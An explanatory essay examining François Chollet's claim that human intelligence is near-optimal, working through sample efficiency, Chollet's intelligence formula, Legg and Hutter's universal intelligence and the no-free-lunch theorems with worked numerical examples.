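# Sample efficiency, the no-free-lunch theorem and whether human intelligence is near-optimal

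## What is the claim that human intelligence is near-optimal?

The claim that human intelligence is near-optimal means that able people already turn experience into skill almost as efficiently as any mind could, so a mind designed to be more intelligent would gain little from the extra intelligence. François Chollet put forward the current form of the claim in March 2026, in a controversial series of posts on X. He is an AI researcher who created the software library Keras and the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC), a well-known test of machine reasoning.

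### Chollet's post

Chollet was objecting to the idea that intelligence, like height, has no upper limit, so that a future machine might have an IQ of 10,000. He wrote that intelligence is "a conversion ratio, with an optimality bound", and that raising it is more like making a ball rounder than making a tower taller. A ball can at best become a perfect sphere, and once it is nearly there, more polishing changes very little. Towell quotes this passage in *Intelligence is a Shape, Not a Scalar*, an April 2026 essay on the programmers' site DEV, and says it sounds reasonable but is mostly wrong.

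An engine's efficiency, for comparison, is the share of heat that it turns into work, and physics sets a maximum for that share. An engineer whose engine already runs close to the maximum can gain almost nothing by making it more efficient, but she can still build a bigger one.

Chollet similarly wrote that smart individuals are not quite at the bound yet. He also expects machines to have advantages that he does not count as intelligence: faster processing, perfect recall and unlimited working memory (what a mind can hold in view at once). He added that people can get most of these through external tools. His view therefore allows for machines outperforming people, but where they do so by a wide margin, he would attribute most of it to speed and memory rather than to a better ratio of experience to skill.

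Chollet had argued against runaway machine intelligence before. *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (2017), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research nonprofit, responds to his earlier case and describes the scenario in dispute. In that scenario, someone builds a "seed AI" slightly better than people at solving problems. It designs a better AI, which designs a better one again, and people soon fall far behind. A low ceiling on the conversion ratio would weaken that loop, because each generation would have less room to improve how well it learns. But it would not stop each generation from running faster or in more copies.

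Chollet's post departs less from the usual picture than its change of metaphor suggests. *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, a paper on how people compare minds, uses the name "linear model" for the assumption that all intelligent beings can be ranked, at least roughly, on a single scale from less to more intelligent. Predictions that intelligence will grow exponentially sometimes rely on this model, because they need a scale on which to measure the growth. Chollet denies that the scale goes on forever, but he still places intelligence on a single scale, since balls can be ranked by roundness.

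### Learning from one example

The argument depends on a few ideas from learning theory, which the example of a child learning a word can introduce. A two-year-old is at the zoo with her father, who points at an animal and says "tapir". The child is the *learner*, and her *task* is to use the word as adults do. Each thing her father tells her about the word is one *sample*, and so far she has one.

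A *hypothesis* is a possible meaning of the word. "Tapir" might mean this species, any four-legged animal, the snout, or anything that stands behind a fence, or it might be this particular animal's name. All of these fit what her father said equally well. To *generalise* is to judge a case that the data do not settle, as the child does when she decides whether the animal in the next enclosure is also a tapir.

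Her *inductive bias* is whatever makes her prefer some generalisations over others that fit the same data. "Bias" is not a criticism here. A learner without any inductive bias would have no grounds for giving the next animal any label.

The child's *prior* is what she brings to the task before her father speaks. Bayesian statistics, which treats learning as the revision of probabilities, defines it as the starting probability of each hypothesis. Suppose that she considers only three hypotheses, and gives 60 per cent to the species, 30 per cent to any four-legged animal and 10 per cent to the animal's own name. Under Bayes' rule, she multiplies each of these figures by the probability that the hypothesis gave to what she then heard, and rescales the results to add up to 100 per cent. To keep the sums easy, assume that each hypothesis gives her father's words a probability of either 100 per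 cent or zero.

- He names the first tapir. All three hypotheses allow this, so her figures stay at 60, 30 and 10.
- He calls a second animal of the same species a tapir. The proper-name hypothesis drops out, and the other two rescale to about 67 and 33.
- He says that the zebra is not a tapir. Only the species remains, at 100.

Another child starts by giving the species a probability of 96 per cent and each of the alternatives 2 per cent. The first sample does no more to separate the hypotheses for her than it did for the first child, but after seeing it she is 96 per cent sure of the right answer.

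*Sample efficiency* means how little data or interaction a learner needs to reach a given level of skill at a task. If the level is 95 per cent confidence in the correct meaning, the first child needs three samples and the second needs one. Both children reasoned equally well, since both followed Bayes' rule, and they differed only in what they believed before they came to the zoo. The second child's prior beliefs would have hurt if the father had been telling them that particular animal's name, because the second child would have applied the word to the next tapir with even more misplaced confidence than the first child.

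This example shows that the least data any learner could need depends on the starting point and the tasks. A child who already knew the word would need no samples, so the minimum is trivially zero unless we fix the starting point. We also have to fix the tasks, because a bias that helps in learning names of species gets in the way of learning names of individuals. To make Chollet's claim testable, we define an *optimality bound* as the best sample efficiency that any learner could reach on a stated set of tasks from a stated starting point.

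### The argument in four premises

The post is only a few sentences long and leaves most of its steps unstated. The full argument depends on four premises, and a different kind of evidence bears on each.

1. Intelligence is sample efficiency. The evidence here is mostly conceptual: whether this definition captures what people want from the word, and what it leaves out.
2. Sample efficiency has a maximum. Mathematical proof decides this, by establishing how little data could suffice for a given set of tasks and a given starting point.
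3. Able humans are close to that maximum. Experiments bear on this when they score people against a calculated best performer.
4. Further gains are therefore marginal. The relevant evidence concerns returns: how much more a learner can achieve once it needs somewhat less data.

In the passage that Towell quotes, Chollet speaks only of a conversion ratio, and "sample efficiency" is Towell's term for it. The term fits what Chollet has published elsewhere, though not perfectly. In *On the Measure of Intelligence*, Chollet (2019) wanted a definition that would allow comparisons between two systems and between systems and people, and he offered a formula for how efficiently a system acquires skills. The *ARC-AGI* page from ARC Prize, the organisation behind the test, defines intelligence as the efficiency of skill-acquisition on unknown tasks. According to The Decoder, an AI news site, Chollet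 has compared skill to travelling on an existing road network and intelligence to building new roads to places the network does not reach. By his definition, a system can be very skilled but not very intelligent if it needed an enormous amount of practice to acquire its skills.

Plain sample efficiency and Chollet's 2019 formula differ in how they treat prior knowledge. The formula counts what a learner already knew against it, as well as the data it used. The second child at the zoo therefore gets little credit under the formula for needing only one sample, since she arrived with most of the answer, while plain sample efficiency gives her full credit. The choice of measure matters a good deal for people, who bring a long evolutionary and personal history to almost every task.

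Not everyone accepts that intelligence is any such ratio. In *On a measure of intelligence*, a discussion prompted by Chollet's paper, Gurevich (2024) doubts that a single number can sum up intelligence. Experts have long disagreed widely about how to define it. Brock (2026), in *Intelligence Is Not a Quantity*, recalls that the computer scientists Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter collected some seventy expert definitions. Chollet is free to choose one of them, but if intelligence includes more than sample efficiency, humans could be as sample-efficient as possible and a far more intelligent mind could still exist.

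Towell identifies maximum sample efficiency with Solomonoff induction, an ideal predictor that considers every possible computer program, gives shorter ones more weight, and updates those weights using the data. No computer can run it, so it is an odd standard for a brain. Towell also appeals to the no-free-lunch theorems, which state that all learners perform equally well on unseen cases when their performance is averaged uniformly over all possible problems. He concludes that any optimum is relative to a particular range of problems. If he is right, the claims that sample efficiency has a maximum and that people are close to it are incomplete unless they specify the tasks.

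"Close" also needs a numerical definition. If a person learns a task from 100 examples, she is near the limit if the best possible learner would need 90, but far from it if that learner would need 10, even if every other existing learner needs a million.

### Three meanings of "near-optimal"

That last case, the person who beats every rival and is still far from the limit, shows how easily the word "near-optimal" can mislead. People use it for at least three different claims:

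- *Best known*: people learn from less data than any other learner that anyone has found or built.
- *Near the limit*: on a stated set of tasks, and from a stated starting point, people need little more data than the mathematical minimum.
- *Hard to improve on*: for any purpose one might care about, a different kind of mind would do only slightly better.

Much of the evidence that comes up in casual argument supports only the claim that people are the best known learners. Towell, setting out Chollet's case before attacking it, cites ARC, whose puzzles ask the solver to infer a rule from a few worked examples. People score about 85 per cent, he writes, while AI systems with vastly more data and computing power score significantly lower. That compares people with the rivals that happen to exist, and the rivals have changed. AI systems have since caught up with people on the first version of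 the test. The least information from which any learner could solve those puzzles stayed exactly where it was while the gap closed. (The new scores do not show that machines now learn from less data than people either. A high score reveals nothing about how much training came before it.)

To show that people are near the limit, someone has to calculate the limit. In some tasks, reaching it is trivial. Every guesser is optimal on a fair coin, because the past tosses contain nothing to learn. Word learning is more impressive. A child who learns "tapir" after someone points to one and says the word once has used the fewest samples possible, since anyone who has to hear a word to learn it needs at least one. Cases like this make Chollet's claim attractive. If most of the thinking that matters is like this, with few examples, a lot of background knowledge and a right answer that human biases already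 favour, then little improvement on human intelligence is possible. A critic has to find tasks that matter where the data contain much more information than people extract from them.

The claim that people are hard to improve on is much stronger than either of the others. It requires people to be near the limit on every set of tasks worth caring about, and it requires that nothing outside the ratio, such as speed, memory or the number of minds at work, makes much difference. Chollet moves toward this claim in his remark about external tools, where he plays down what machines gain from their memory and speed. His conclusion that any improvement is marginal is modest if it concerns only the ratio. It is a forecast of how far machines could surpass people only if he means it in the stronger sense.

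Towell disagrees with him on this point. Towell concedes that sample efficiency has a maximum and that people are close to it, but he denies that human intelligence is near-optimal in general, because he considers sample efficiency one dimension among many. Another is what he calls compositional depth, the number of interacting things a mind can relate to one another at the same time. His main example is AlphaFold, an AI system that predicts the three-dimensional shapes of proteins, a problem that scientists with supercomputers had worked on for decades.

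AlphaFold is good evidence that machines can readily outperform people at some tasks, but poor evidence about sample efficiency, because it learned from a very large collection of protein structures that human experimenters had determined one by one. A defender of Chollet can accept everything Towell reports about AlphaFold and attribute its success to greater resources rather than more efficient learning.

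## Can intelligence be measured by sample efficiency?

A defender of Chollet can set AlphaFold aside only if a system can be very skilled without being very intelligent. Chollet (2019) argued that this is possible. He objected that AI researchers had long measured skill at particular tasks, such as chess, when a developer can reach any level of such skill by adding training data or built-in knowledge. One of his examples is OpenAI Five, an AI system that played the video game Dota 2. It needed 45,000 years of game time to learn, as the blog post *Notes on 'On the Measure of Intelligence'* (2022) recounts, while professional players need fewer than ten. It beat human players at first, but they could beat it after a few days of practice.

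Chollet's measure therefore counts both a system's initial knowledge and the data it received against it. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026), a comparison of definitions of general AI, gives the main reason for measuring intelligence this way: high scores on familiar tasks do not show whether a system can handle a problem with a structure that its preparation did not cover.

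### Chollet's formula

The formula comes from algorithmic information theory, which measures information by the length of computer programs. The *algorithmic complexity* of something, written H, is the length of the shortest program that produces it. A string of a trillion zeros has low complexity because a short loop can print it. A long series of coin tosses usually has high complexity because the program has to list the results. H(A | B) is the length of the shortest program that produces A when given B, so it is small if B contains most of the information in A.

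For any task, let the *solution* be the shortest program that performs the task at the required level. Chollet's measure is then:

$$\text{Intelligence} = \operatorname*{average}_{T \,\in\, \text{scope}} \left[ \omega_T \, \theta_T \sum_{C} p_C \, \frac{GD}{P + E} \right]$$

- *Scope* is the set of tasks T that the tester averages over.
- The *skill threshold*, θ, is the level of performance that counts as having learned the task. The weight ω puts skill at different tasks on a common scale and reflects how much the tester values each one.
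- A *curriculum*, C, is a sequence of situations and feedback that the system might meet in training, and p is its probability. Only curricula that bring the system up to the threshold enter the sum.
- *Generalisation difficulty*, GD, is the share of the solution still missing when one already has two things: the shortest program that does perfectly on the training situations, and the system as it was before training. It is 0 if these give the whole solution away, and close to 1 if they give away almost nothing.
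- *Priors*, P, is the share of the solution that the system contained before training. Knowledge that has no bearing on the task does not count.
- *Experience*, E, is the relevant new information in the training data, added up step by step and divided by the length of the solution. Information that the system already holds adds nothing. Information that it has lost and meets again counts again.

A system scores highly if it needs little prior knowledge and experience to reach the threshold on tasks whose solutions its preparation did not reveal. Chollet called this a "conversion rate" in 2019, seven years before his post about the ball.

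### A worked example

Suppose a task has a 1,000-bit solution and a single curriculum, with the weights set so that ω times θ equals 1. The shortest program that fits the training situations supplies 300 bits of the solution. The training data also contain the other 700 bits, but only a learner that looks beyond that program will find them.

Three hypothetical systems reach the same skill, which requires a 1,000-bit solution. The Veteran starts with 600 bits of the solution and takes the remaining 400 from the data. The Novice starts with 100 bits and takes 900 from the data. The Forgetter starts with the same 100 bits as the Novice, but forgets so much of the data that it has to take in 1,900 bits before it has the whole solution.

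| System | Priors (P) | Experience (E) | P + E | Generalisation difficulty (GD) | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Veteran | 0.6 | 0.4 | 1.0 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Novice | 0.1 | 0.9 | 1.0 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Forgetter | 0.1 | 1.9 | 2.0 | 0.6 | 0.3 |

The Novice scores six times as high as the Veteran, even though P + E is the same for both, because their numerators differ. The Veteran's makers left it only 100 bits to find beyond what its starting knowledge and the obvious reading of the training data supplied. The Forgetter's task was as difficult as the Novice's, but it scores half as high because it wastes data.

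Plain sample efficiency would rank the Veteran first, as it did the second child at the zoo, because the Veteran needed less than half as much information from the data as the Novice. Anyone who claims that people are close to the maximum therefore has to specify which of the two measures they mean.

### Does the formula imply a maximum?

The formula alone does not imply an upper limit. GD can be at most 1, but the formula allows the denominator, P + E, to shrink towards zero, so the fraction can grow without limit.

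Except by luck, a system cannot produce a solution that it neither contained nor received, and this limits its score. If the system holds the whole solution at the end of its training, its priors and experience must together cover all of it, so P + E is at least 1. The fraction for each task is then at most GD, which is at most 1. The Novice in the example has reached the limit for its task because it wasted nothing. For a whole scope, no system can score more than the average of ω times θ, and the tester picks those weights.

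This ceiling may not hold. A system might pass the threshold with a long program that contains little information about the shortest one. It would then have learned the task without covering "the solution" in Chollet's sense, and P + E could fall below 1.

The ceiling also depends on the programming language used to measure length. Gurevich gives an example in which the solution is 100 bits long and 1 bit is still missing, so GD is 0.01. He then switches to a language in which every program is a million bits longer. GD becomes 1,000,001 divided by 1,000,100, which is almost 1, although the task has not changed. The whole fraction changes even more. P and E measure differences between program lengths, so the extra million bits cancel out of them before they are divided by the solution's new length. If P + E was 1 in the old language, it is about 0.0001 in the new one, and the fraction rises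 from 0.01 to about 10,000. Gurevich accepts that a tester can in principle avoid this by choosing a language with little overhead, but the formula does not specify which language to use.

Even where the ceiling holds, it limits information rather than the number of examples. Suppose three examples are enough in principle to determine a rule. One system learns the rule from those three. Another stores all three but learns the rule only after 10,000 more. The extra examples contain no information about the rule that the first three lacked, so they add nothing to E, and both systems get the same score even though the second needed more than 3,000 times as many examples. A learner could therefore reach the formula's maximum while needing far more examples than necessary.

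So Chollet's definition does not establish the bound in his 2026 post, which needs evidence about people. In 2019 he wrote that he saw no a priori reason to treat human efficiency as an upper bound. That is compatible with the 2026 claim, because people might still turn out to be near a limit that his definition did not set.

### Universal intelligence

The best-known formal rival to Chollet's measure scores what a system achieves. Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, picture an agent that exchanges signals with an environment. The agent acts, and the environment returns an observation and a reward. Almost any game, test or job fits this description, with the reward standing for success. The total reward in any environment is at most 1. An agent's *universal intelligence* is the reward it can expect in every environment that a computer could simulate, added together with more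 weight on simpler environments:

$$\Upsilon(\pi) = \sum_{\mu} 2^{-K(\mu)} \, V_\mu^\pi$$

Here π is the agent, μ is an environment, V is the total reward the agent can expect there, and K is the environment's algorithmic complexity, which Chollet writes as H. Each extra bit of complexity halves an environment's weight, so an environment with a complexity of 10 bits counts about a thousand times as much as one with 20.

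The weights express Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest explanation that fits. Legg and Hutter illustrate it with an intelligence test question about which number comes after 2, 4, 6, 8. Most people answer 10, but a polynomial that fits the same four numbers gives 58 next. We call the person who answers 10 intelligent because she chose the simpler rule.

Some agent must score highest on this measure, because the weights are fixed and no environment gives a total reward above 1. Legg and Hutter identify this agent as AIXI, which extends Solomonoff induction from predicting to acting by taking the action with the highest expected reward. No computer can run AIXI either.

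They did not expect people to come close to this maximum. They wrote that much of the human brain is specialised for human senses, and that a person's universal intelligence might not be very high even compared with some machine learning algorithms, though this is hard to know without experiments.

The two measures often agree. Legg and Hutter give a low score to Deep Blue, IBM's chess computer, because chess is only one environment and has little weight, since it is fairly complex. Chollet's measure also gives it a low score, because its programmers supplied the skill. Both measures also reward fast learning. Under Legg and Hutter's measure, an agent that works out its environment sooner collects more reward, and they say that such an agent could be thought of as "data efficient".

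Intelligence and sample efficiency diverge when a system starts with a lot of built-in knowledge. Suppose a machine, the Library, has the best strategy for an enormous number of simple games stored in it by its makers. The stored games make up 90 per cent of the total weight. Each game has ten rounds and gives a reward of at most 0.1 per round. The Library needs one round to recognise a stored game, then plays perfectly and scores 0.9. It scores nothing in other games. A second machine, the Beginner, has no stored strategies, but it can learn any of the games in three rounds and scores 0.7 every time.

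If we scale the weights to add up to 1, the Library's universal intelligence is 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81, and the Beginner's is 0.7. Chollet's measure ranks the Beginner higher, because the Beginner scores above zero and the Library scores zero. The Library's starting state already contains the solution to every stored game, so GD is zero for those games, and the Library never reaches the threshold in the others.

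Legg and Hutter would stand by their ranking. They write that they do not care whether an agent succeeds through a clever algorithm or a gigantic table of precomputed answers, so long as it succeeds widely. That view is sensible for someone who wants to predict what the two machines will accomplish. Chollet would reply that the people who filled the Library deserve the credit for its success.

### Measuring priors

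Chollet's measure is hard to calculate in practice, and harder for people than for machines. Calculating P for a person would require a complete description of her brain before she began the task, and the shortest program that turns this description into the solution. No general method finds shortest programs, and Gurevich shows that no computable function can even estimate their lengths to within a fixed margin of error.

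Chollet accepts that quantifying priors is impractical, so he proposes holding them equal between people and machines. The puzzles in ARC are meant to require only knowledge that almost everyone has from early in life, such as how to handle small numbers and simple shapes, and that objects hold together, persist and affect one another by contact. If a developer gives her system only this knowledge, she can compare it with people on the same few examples and at the same skill threshold without quantifying anyone's priors.

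This experimental design is reasonable, but it works only if the list of prior knowledge is complete. *Notes on 'On the Measure of Intelligence'* points out that the puzzles' two-dimensional grids suit human eyes particularly well and that a plain list would be a more neutral format. If people bring visual habits that the list of prior knowledge omits, the test counts some of what they already know as intelligence.

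Holding priors equal also only lets us compare learners with each other. Calculating how far either is from the limit still requires a precise description of the priors they share.

### Choosing the tasks

The score is an average over tasks, so it depends heavily on which tasks are chosen. *Notes on 'On the Measure of Intelligence'* illustrates this with physical fitness. Some people are obviously fitter than others, but if fitness meant average performance at a random position in the solar system, everyone would score zero, because nobody can do anything in outer space.

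According to the same blog post, people have good instincts for geometry in two or three dimensions but find even the simplest four-dimensional problems impossible. Suppose a person scores 90 per cent on three-dimensional puzzles and zero on four-dimensional ones, and every puzzle carries the same maximum score. With the same ability, she would score 81 per cent overall on a test where a tenth of the puzzles are four-dimensional and 45 per cent on one where half are.

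Chollet agrees that the choice is subjective and defends a human-centered one. He rejects Legg and Hutter's attempt to define intelligence over all computable environments, and argues that a measure meant for comparisons with people should cover the tasks that people can learn. This choice is coherent and makes the definition usable, but it also makes it easier for people to count as near-optimal, because it excludes the tasks at which they would do worst.

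In *SuperARC*, Hernández-Espinosa, Ozelim and colleagues propose a "human-agnostic" test that scores AI systems on how well they compress and predict data, using problems of increasing complexity. They criticise tests that depend on human-centred questions and expected answers. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* warns that Chollet's approach with the ARC puzzles risks tying intelligence so closely to one kind of abstract puzzle that the test measures a talent for that kind of puzzle.

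### Final skill, speed and cost

A ratio also does not show how far a learner eventually gets. Suppose one student reaches 80 per cent accuracy after ten examples but never gets past 85, while another takes fifty examples to reach 80 per cent and reaches 99 after two hundred. The first student is five times as sample-efficient if the threshold is 80 per cent, but gets no score if it is 95, because she never reaches it. Chen (2026), in *On the universal definition of intelligence*, objects on similar grounds that defining intelligence as learning efficiency assumes a constant rate of learning, and that most learning has no definite endpoint at which to measure it.

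Chollet partly deals with this by offering a second version of the formula, which sets the threshold at the highest skill the system can reach. This version gives credit for final skill, but the tester has to decide how much an extra point of skill is worth compared with an extra example saved, and which student counts as more intelligent depends on her weights.

The formula also leaves out computing power, time, energy and risk. Chollet notes that efficiency could be measured in terms of any of these, but he considers only efficiency with information. Two systems that learn chess from the same games get the same score even if one needs an hour and the other a century. Many definitions of intelligence do include limits on resources. Legg and Hutter's collection has one from the inventor Ray Kurzweil, who defines intelligence as the ability to make the best use of limited resources, including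 time, to achieve goals.

Legg and Hutter agree with Chollet on this point. They argue that if a rat could learn and solve problems as well as a person, we would not call it more intelligent than the person because its brain was smaller. The argument seems right about brain size but less convincing about time, since people commonly take quickness as a sign of intelligence and exam boards set time limits.

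### Intelligence and skill

Chollet's reply to most of these complaints is that they confuse intelligence, which he defines as the process of acquiring skills, with the skills it produces. On his view, final performance, speed and accumulated knowledge can matter enormously without being intelligence.

Chen, following the philosopher Rudolf Carnap, argues that definitions of this kind are neither true nor false and that we should judge them by how satisfactory they are. A good definition is exact, simple, scientifically fruitful and reasonably close to ordinary usage. Defining intelligence as the time someone takes to run 100 metres would be exact but far from ordinary usage. Chollet's definition is much closer, since people call someone bright for picking things up quickly. Chen prefers to define intelligence as the ability to predict the future accurately and to benefit from the predictions.

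Gurevich says skill-acquisition efficiency is surely a manifestation of intelligence, but he doubts that such a broad idea reduces entirely to it. This middle position seems about right. Gurevich also put the question to Leslie Valiant, a computer scientist and Turing Award winner, who replied that Chollet has a model and asked what real-world phenomenon it corresponds to. Valiant doubts that any model could match the everyday notion of intelligence, and in his own work he defines a different ability, which he calls educability.

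## What do the no-free-lunch theorems prove?

A tester who doesn't want to choose between tasks could weight every possible task equally. According to the no-free-lunch theorems, no learner would then do better on average than any other. David Wolpert, a physicist and computer scientist, published the theorem for learning from examples in 1996, and he and William Macready published a companion theorem for search in 1997. Towell used the theorems against Chollet, and other writers have drawn much stronger conclusions from them.

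### The theorem for learning

Take a finite set of inputs and a finite set of labels. A *target function*, f, gives each input its correct label. The learner sees a training set, d, which lists some of the inputs with their labels, and then guesses the labels of the others. Let Φ be the share of those unseen inputs that it gets wrong. In the restatement by Wolpert (2020), in *What is important about the No Free Lunch theorems?*, any two learners A and B have the same expected error if every target function is equally likely:

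$$\mathbb{E}(\Phi \mid d, A) = \mathbb{E}(\Phi \mid d, B)$$

Lattimore and Hutter (2011) show in *No Free Lunch versus Occam's Razor in Supervised Learning* that, under the theorem's assumptions, every learner can expect to get (k − 1)/k of the unseen cases wrong when there are k possible labels. This is the same error rate as random guessing, and with two labels it is half.

The theorem holds only if the learner is tested solely on inputs it has not seen. Suppose there are eight inputs, each with one of two possible labels, and the learner has seen six of them. If it remembers the labels of those six and guesses the other two, it makes one mistake on average across all eight inputs. If it forgets them and guesses all eight, it makes four. *The no-free-lunch theorems of supervised learning* (Sterkenburg and Grünwald, 2021) points out that most of learning theory counts all the inputs, whereas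 Wolpert considers the unseen ones a more natural test of generalisation.

All mistakes must also count the same. Suppose instead that the labels are the numbers from 0 to 18 and the penalty is the square of the distance from the right answer. A learner that always guesses 9 then has an average penalty of 30, and one that always guesses 0 has an average penalty of 111, even though every function is equally likely.

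Most of the argument is about the equal weighting of target functions. Under that weighting, every learner gets the same average, so none could do better and all are optimal, including people and a learner that guesses by tossing a coin. Chollet's claim that human intelligence is near-optimal is therefore only interesting for a narrower range of tasks.

### A proof by counting

Sterkenburg and Grünwald use the example of predicting whether a bowl of oatmeal will be tasty from its temperature, colour and smell. If each feature has two values, there are 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 kinds of bowl. A target function labels each kind tasty (1) or not tasty (0), so there are 2⁸ = 256 target functions. Suppose that the learner has tried six kinds of bowl and disliked them all. Four functions still fit:

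| Hot | Bright | Smelly | Label seen | f₁ | f₂ | f₃ | f₄ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | none | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | none | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

The learner can complete the last two rows in four ways. The number of mistakes it makes depends on which function is true:

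| Guess for the last two rows | f₁ | f₂ | f₃ | f₄ | Average mistakes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| 0, 1 | 1 | 0 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| 1, 0 | 1 | 2 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1, 1 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

A learner that predicts more bad oatmeal guesses 0, 0, and one that predicts a change guesses 1, 1. Both make an average of one mistake in two guesses.

The six labels the learner saw could have come out in 2⁶ = 64 ways, and each is consistent with four of the 256 functions. The learner may respond differently to each of the 64, but its average error over the four functions is always one half, so its average error over all 256 is also one half.

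### Nineteen numbers

Ebtekar, Hutter and Sutherland (2026), in *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction*, count the functions that fit the data for any finite number of inputs and labels. With n inputs, k possible labels and m inputs already seen, k^(n−m) functions fit. For any unseen input, k^(n−m−1) of those functions give it a particular label, because the labels of the other n − m − 1 unseen inputs can still vary. Each label is therefore given by 1/k of the functions that fit, whatever the data were.

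In their main example, the inputs and the labels are both the whole numbers from 0 to 18. The learner observes that 4 goes to 4, 8 goes to 8 and 11 goes to 11, and has to predict where 0 goes. Each of the sixteen remaining inputs can have any of 19 labels, so 19¹⁶ functions, or about 288 quintillion, fit the observations. About 15 quintillion of them send 0 to 0, and the same number send it to each of the other eighteen values.

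Most people would guess 0, because they would think of the function f₁(x) = x. A rival function is

$$f_2(x) = x + (x-4)(x-8)(x-11)$$

where the arithmetic wraps round at 19, as a clock's does at 12. The product is zero at each of the three observed inputs, so f₂ fits the data perfectly. It sends 0 to 9.

Statisticians usually advise choosing from a small class of functions, because a large class will contain some that fit by accident. This advice favours f₁ if we treat f₁ as one of the 361 straight lines in this number system and f₂ as one of the 130,321 polynomials of degree three or less. But f₂ also belongs to a class of 361 functions, the cubics that begin with x³ − 4x². That class looks contrived, but Ebtekar and colleagues ask what makes it look that way other than the reader's existing preference for straight lines. If f₂ is the true function, a learner does well choosing from the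 contrived class and badly choosing from the straight lines.

A general preference for low-degree polynomials would not solve this either. The function that sends every input below 10 to 0 and every other input to 10 is easy to describe, but low-degree polynomials fit it badly.

### Past problems and evolution

Ebtekar and colleagues prove that people's preference for straight lines cannot have started from seeing straight lines work, because learning which functions to expect is itself a learning problem.

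The oatmeal example can illustrate the meta-theorem. Suppose that tastes can differ, so each person has her own target function, one of the 256. A learner studies ten people completely and finds that all ten like a bowl exactly when it is hot. There are 256 ways of assigning functions to eleven people that match these ten, one for each function the eleventh person could have. If all assignments are equally likely, "tasty if hot" is no more likely for her than any other function, and she is as unpredictable as the first person was.

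Evolution alone does not get around the theorems, even though it gives people biases that they never had to learn. Ebtekar and colleagues illustrate this with an imaginary, infinitely large population of creatures. Each creature's genes make it compute one function on the numbers from 0 to 18. Every day the environment presents one number, and only the creatures that return the same number survive. The first three numbers are 4, 8 and 11, so by the fourth day every surviving creature handles those correctly. If the original population contained every function equally often, only 1 in 19 of the survivors (about 5 per cent) will get the fourth number right, the same survival rate as on the first day.

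The outcome is very different if the original population slightly favours the right function. Suppose one creature in a thousand computes f₁ and the rest are spread evenly over all the functions. Every f₁ creature survives the first three days, while only 1 in 6,859 of the others does. About 87 per cent of the survivors compute f₁, and about 88 per cent of the population survives the fourth day.

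Selection can turn a weak bias into a strong one, but it cannot produce the first bias. Ebtekar and colleagues suggest that life did not start from a uniform population. Molecules can arrange themselves into simple computing machines, and the functions that simple circuits compute would have turned up more often than others. The meta-theorem rules out only an evolutionary process that began with no bias, so it is compatible with evolution having given people excellent priors.

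### The theorem for search

In search, the learner chooses which inputs to examine and tries to find one with a good value. Wolpert and Macready's theorem covers algorithms that never examine the same input twice, and it allows any measure of performance that depends only on the values found. Let m be the number of inputs examined. Then the total expected performance over all functions,

$$\sum_f \mathbb{E}(\Phi \mid f, m, A),$$

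is the same for every search algorithm A.

Suppose each of three boxes either contains a prize or is empty, so there are eight possible arrangements. Whichever box a searcher opens first, it contains a prize in four of them. Her first prize is in the second box she opens in two more, and in the third box in one more. The last arrangement has no prizes. She cannot improve these results by choosing each box based on what she has already found, because an empty first box gives no information about the other two.

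Wolpert illustrates the theorems with algorithms that search for the lowest point of a landscape. Averaged over all possible landscapes, an algorithm that moves downhill does no better than one that moves uphill.

All algorithms can still perform equally when some functions are left out. Igel and Toussaint's *Recent Results on No-Free-Lunch Theorems for Optimization* describes a sharper version of the theorem, in which all algorithms perform equally on a set of equally likely functions if and only if the set is *closed under permutation*. This means that shuffling the values of any function in the set among the inputs always gives a function in the set.

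The three arrangements with exactly one prize form a closed set, because moving the prize to another box gives another of the three. Every order of opening the boxes is equally good on average over this set. But if the prize is always in box 1 or box 2, the set is not closed, and a searcher who opens box 3 last needs 1.5 attempts on average, while one who opens it first needs 2.5.

Closed sets are rare. With three boxes, only 15 of the 255 non-empty sets of arrangements are closed. Igel and Toussaint report that the share becomes negligible in general and that the classes of problems people meet in practice are unlikely to be closed. Wolpert warns that knowing the real world's problems are not uniformly distributed does not show which algorithm suits them. Similarly, someone who knows that one of the boxes is never used, but not which one, still has no idea where to start.

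### Does every problem need its own learner?

The example of the eight kinds of oatmeal is enough to show that the theorems don't imply that a designer has to build a special learner for each kind of problem, although people often read them that way.

A learner might consider only eight rules: a bowl is always tasty, never tasty, or tasty depending on just one of the three features, in either direction. No two of these rules agree on all six bowls that the learner has tried in the table above. If one of the eight is true, the learner identifies it and labels the other two bowls correctly. It mislabels both of those bowls on eight other functions, which follow one of the rules on the first six bowls and break it on the last two. On the remaining 240 functions it averages one half, as every other learner does. In a world that contains only the eight rules, this one learner is perfect at every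 task.

AISafety.info, an introductory website on AI safety, likewise argues that a general AI has to perform well only in our universe, which is highly structured.

Lattimore and Hutter formalise this argument. They object that the uniform average makes learning impossible by assumption. It implies that even after a thousand years of blue skies, a green sky tomorrow is just as likely as a blue one. They replace the uniform average with the prior of Solomonoff induction, which favours short programs, and prove that some learner then has an expected error below one half.

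The proof considers a case where the labels are 0 and 1 and only a fixed number of inputs remain unseen. If every label so far has been 1, the learner guesses 1 for the rest. The function that is always 1 has a short program, so its probability stays above some fixed value however many inputs there are. The functions that are 1 on every seen input and then change have a total probability that shrinks towards zero as the number of inputs grows. The learner therefore gains more than it loses. On all other data, it can do at least as well as chance.

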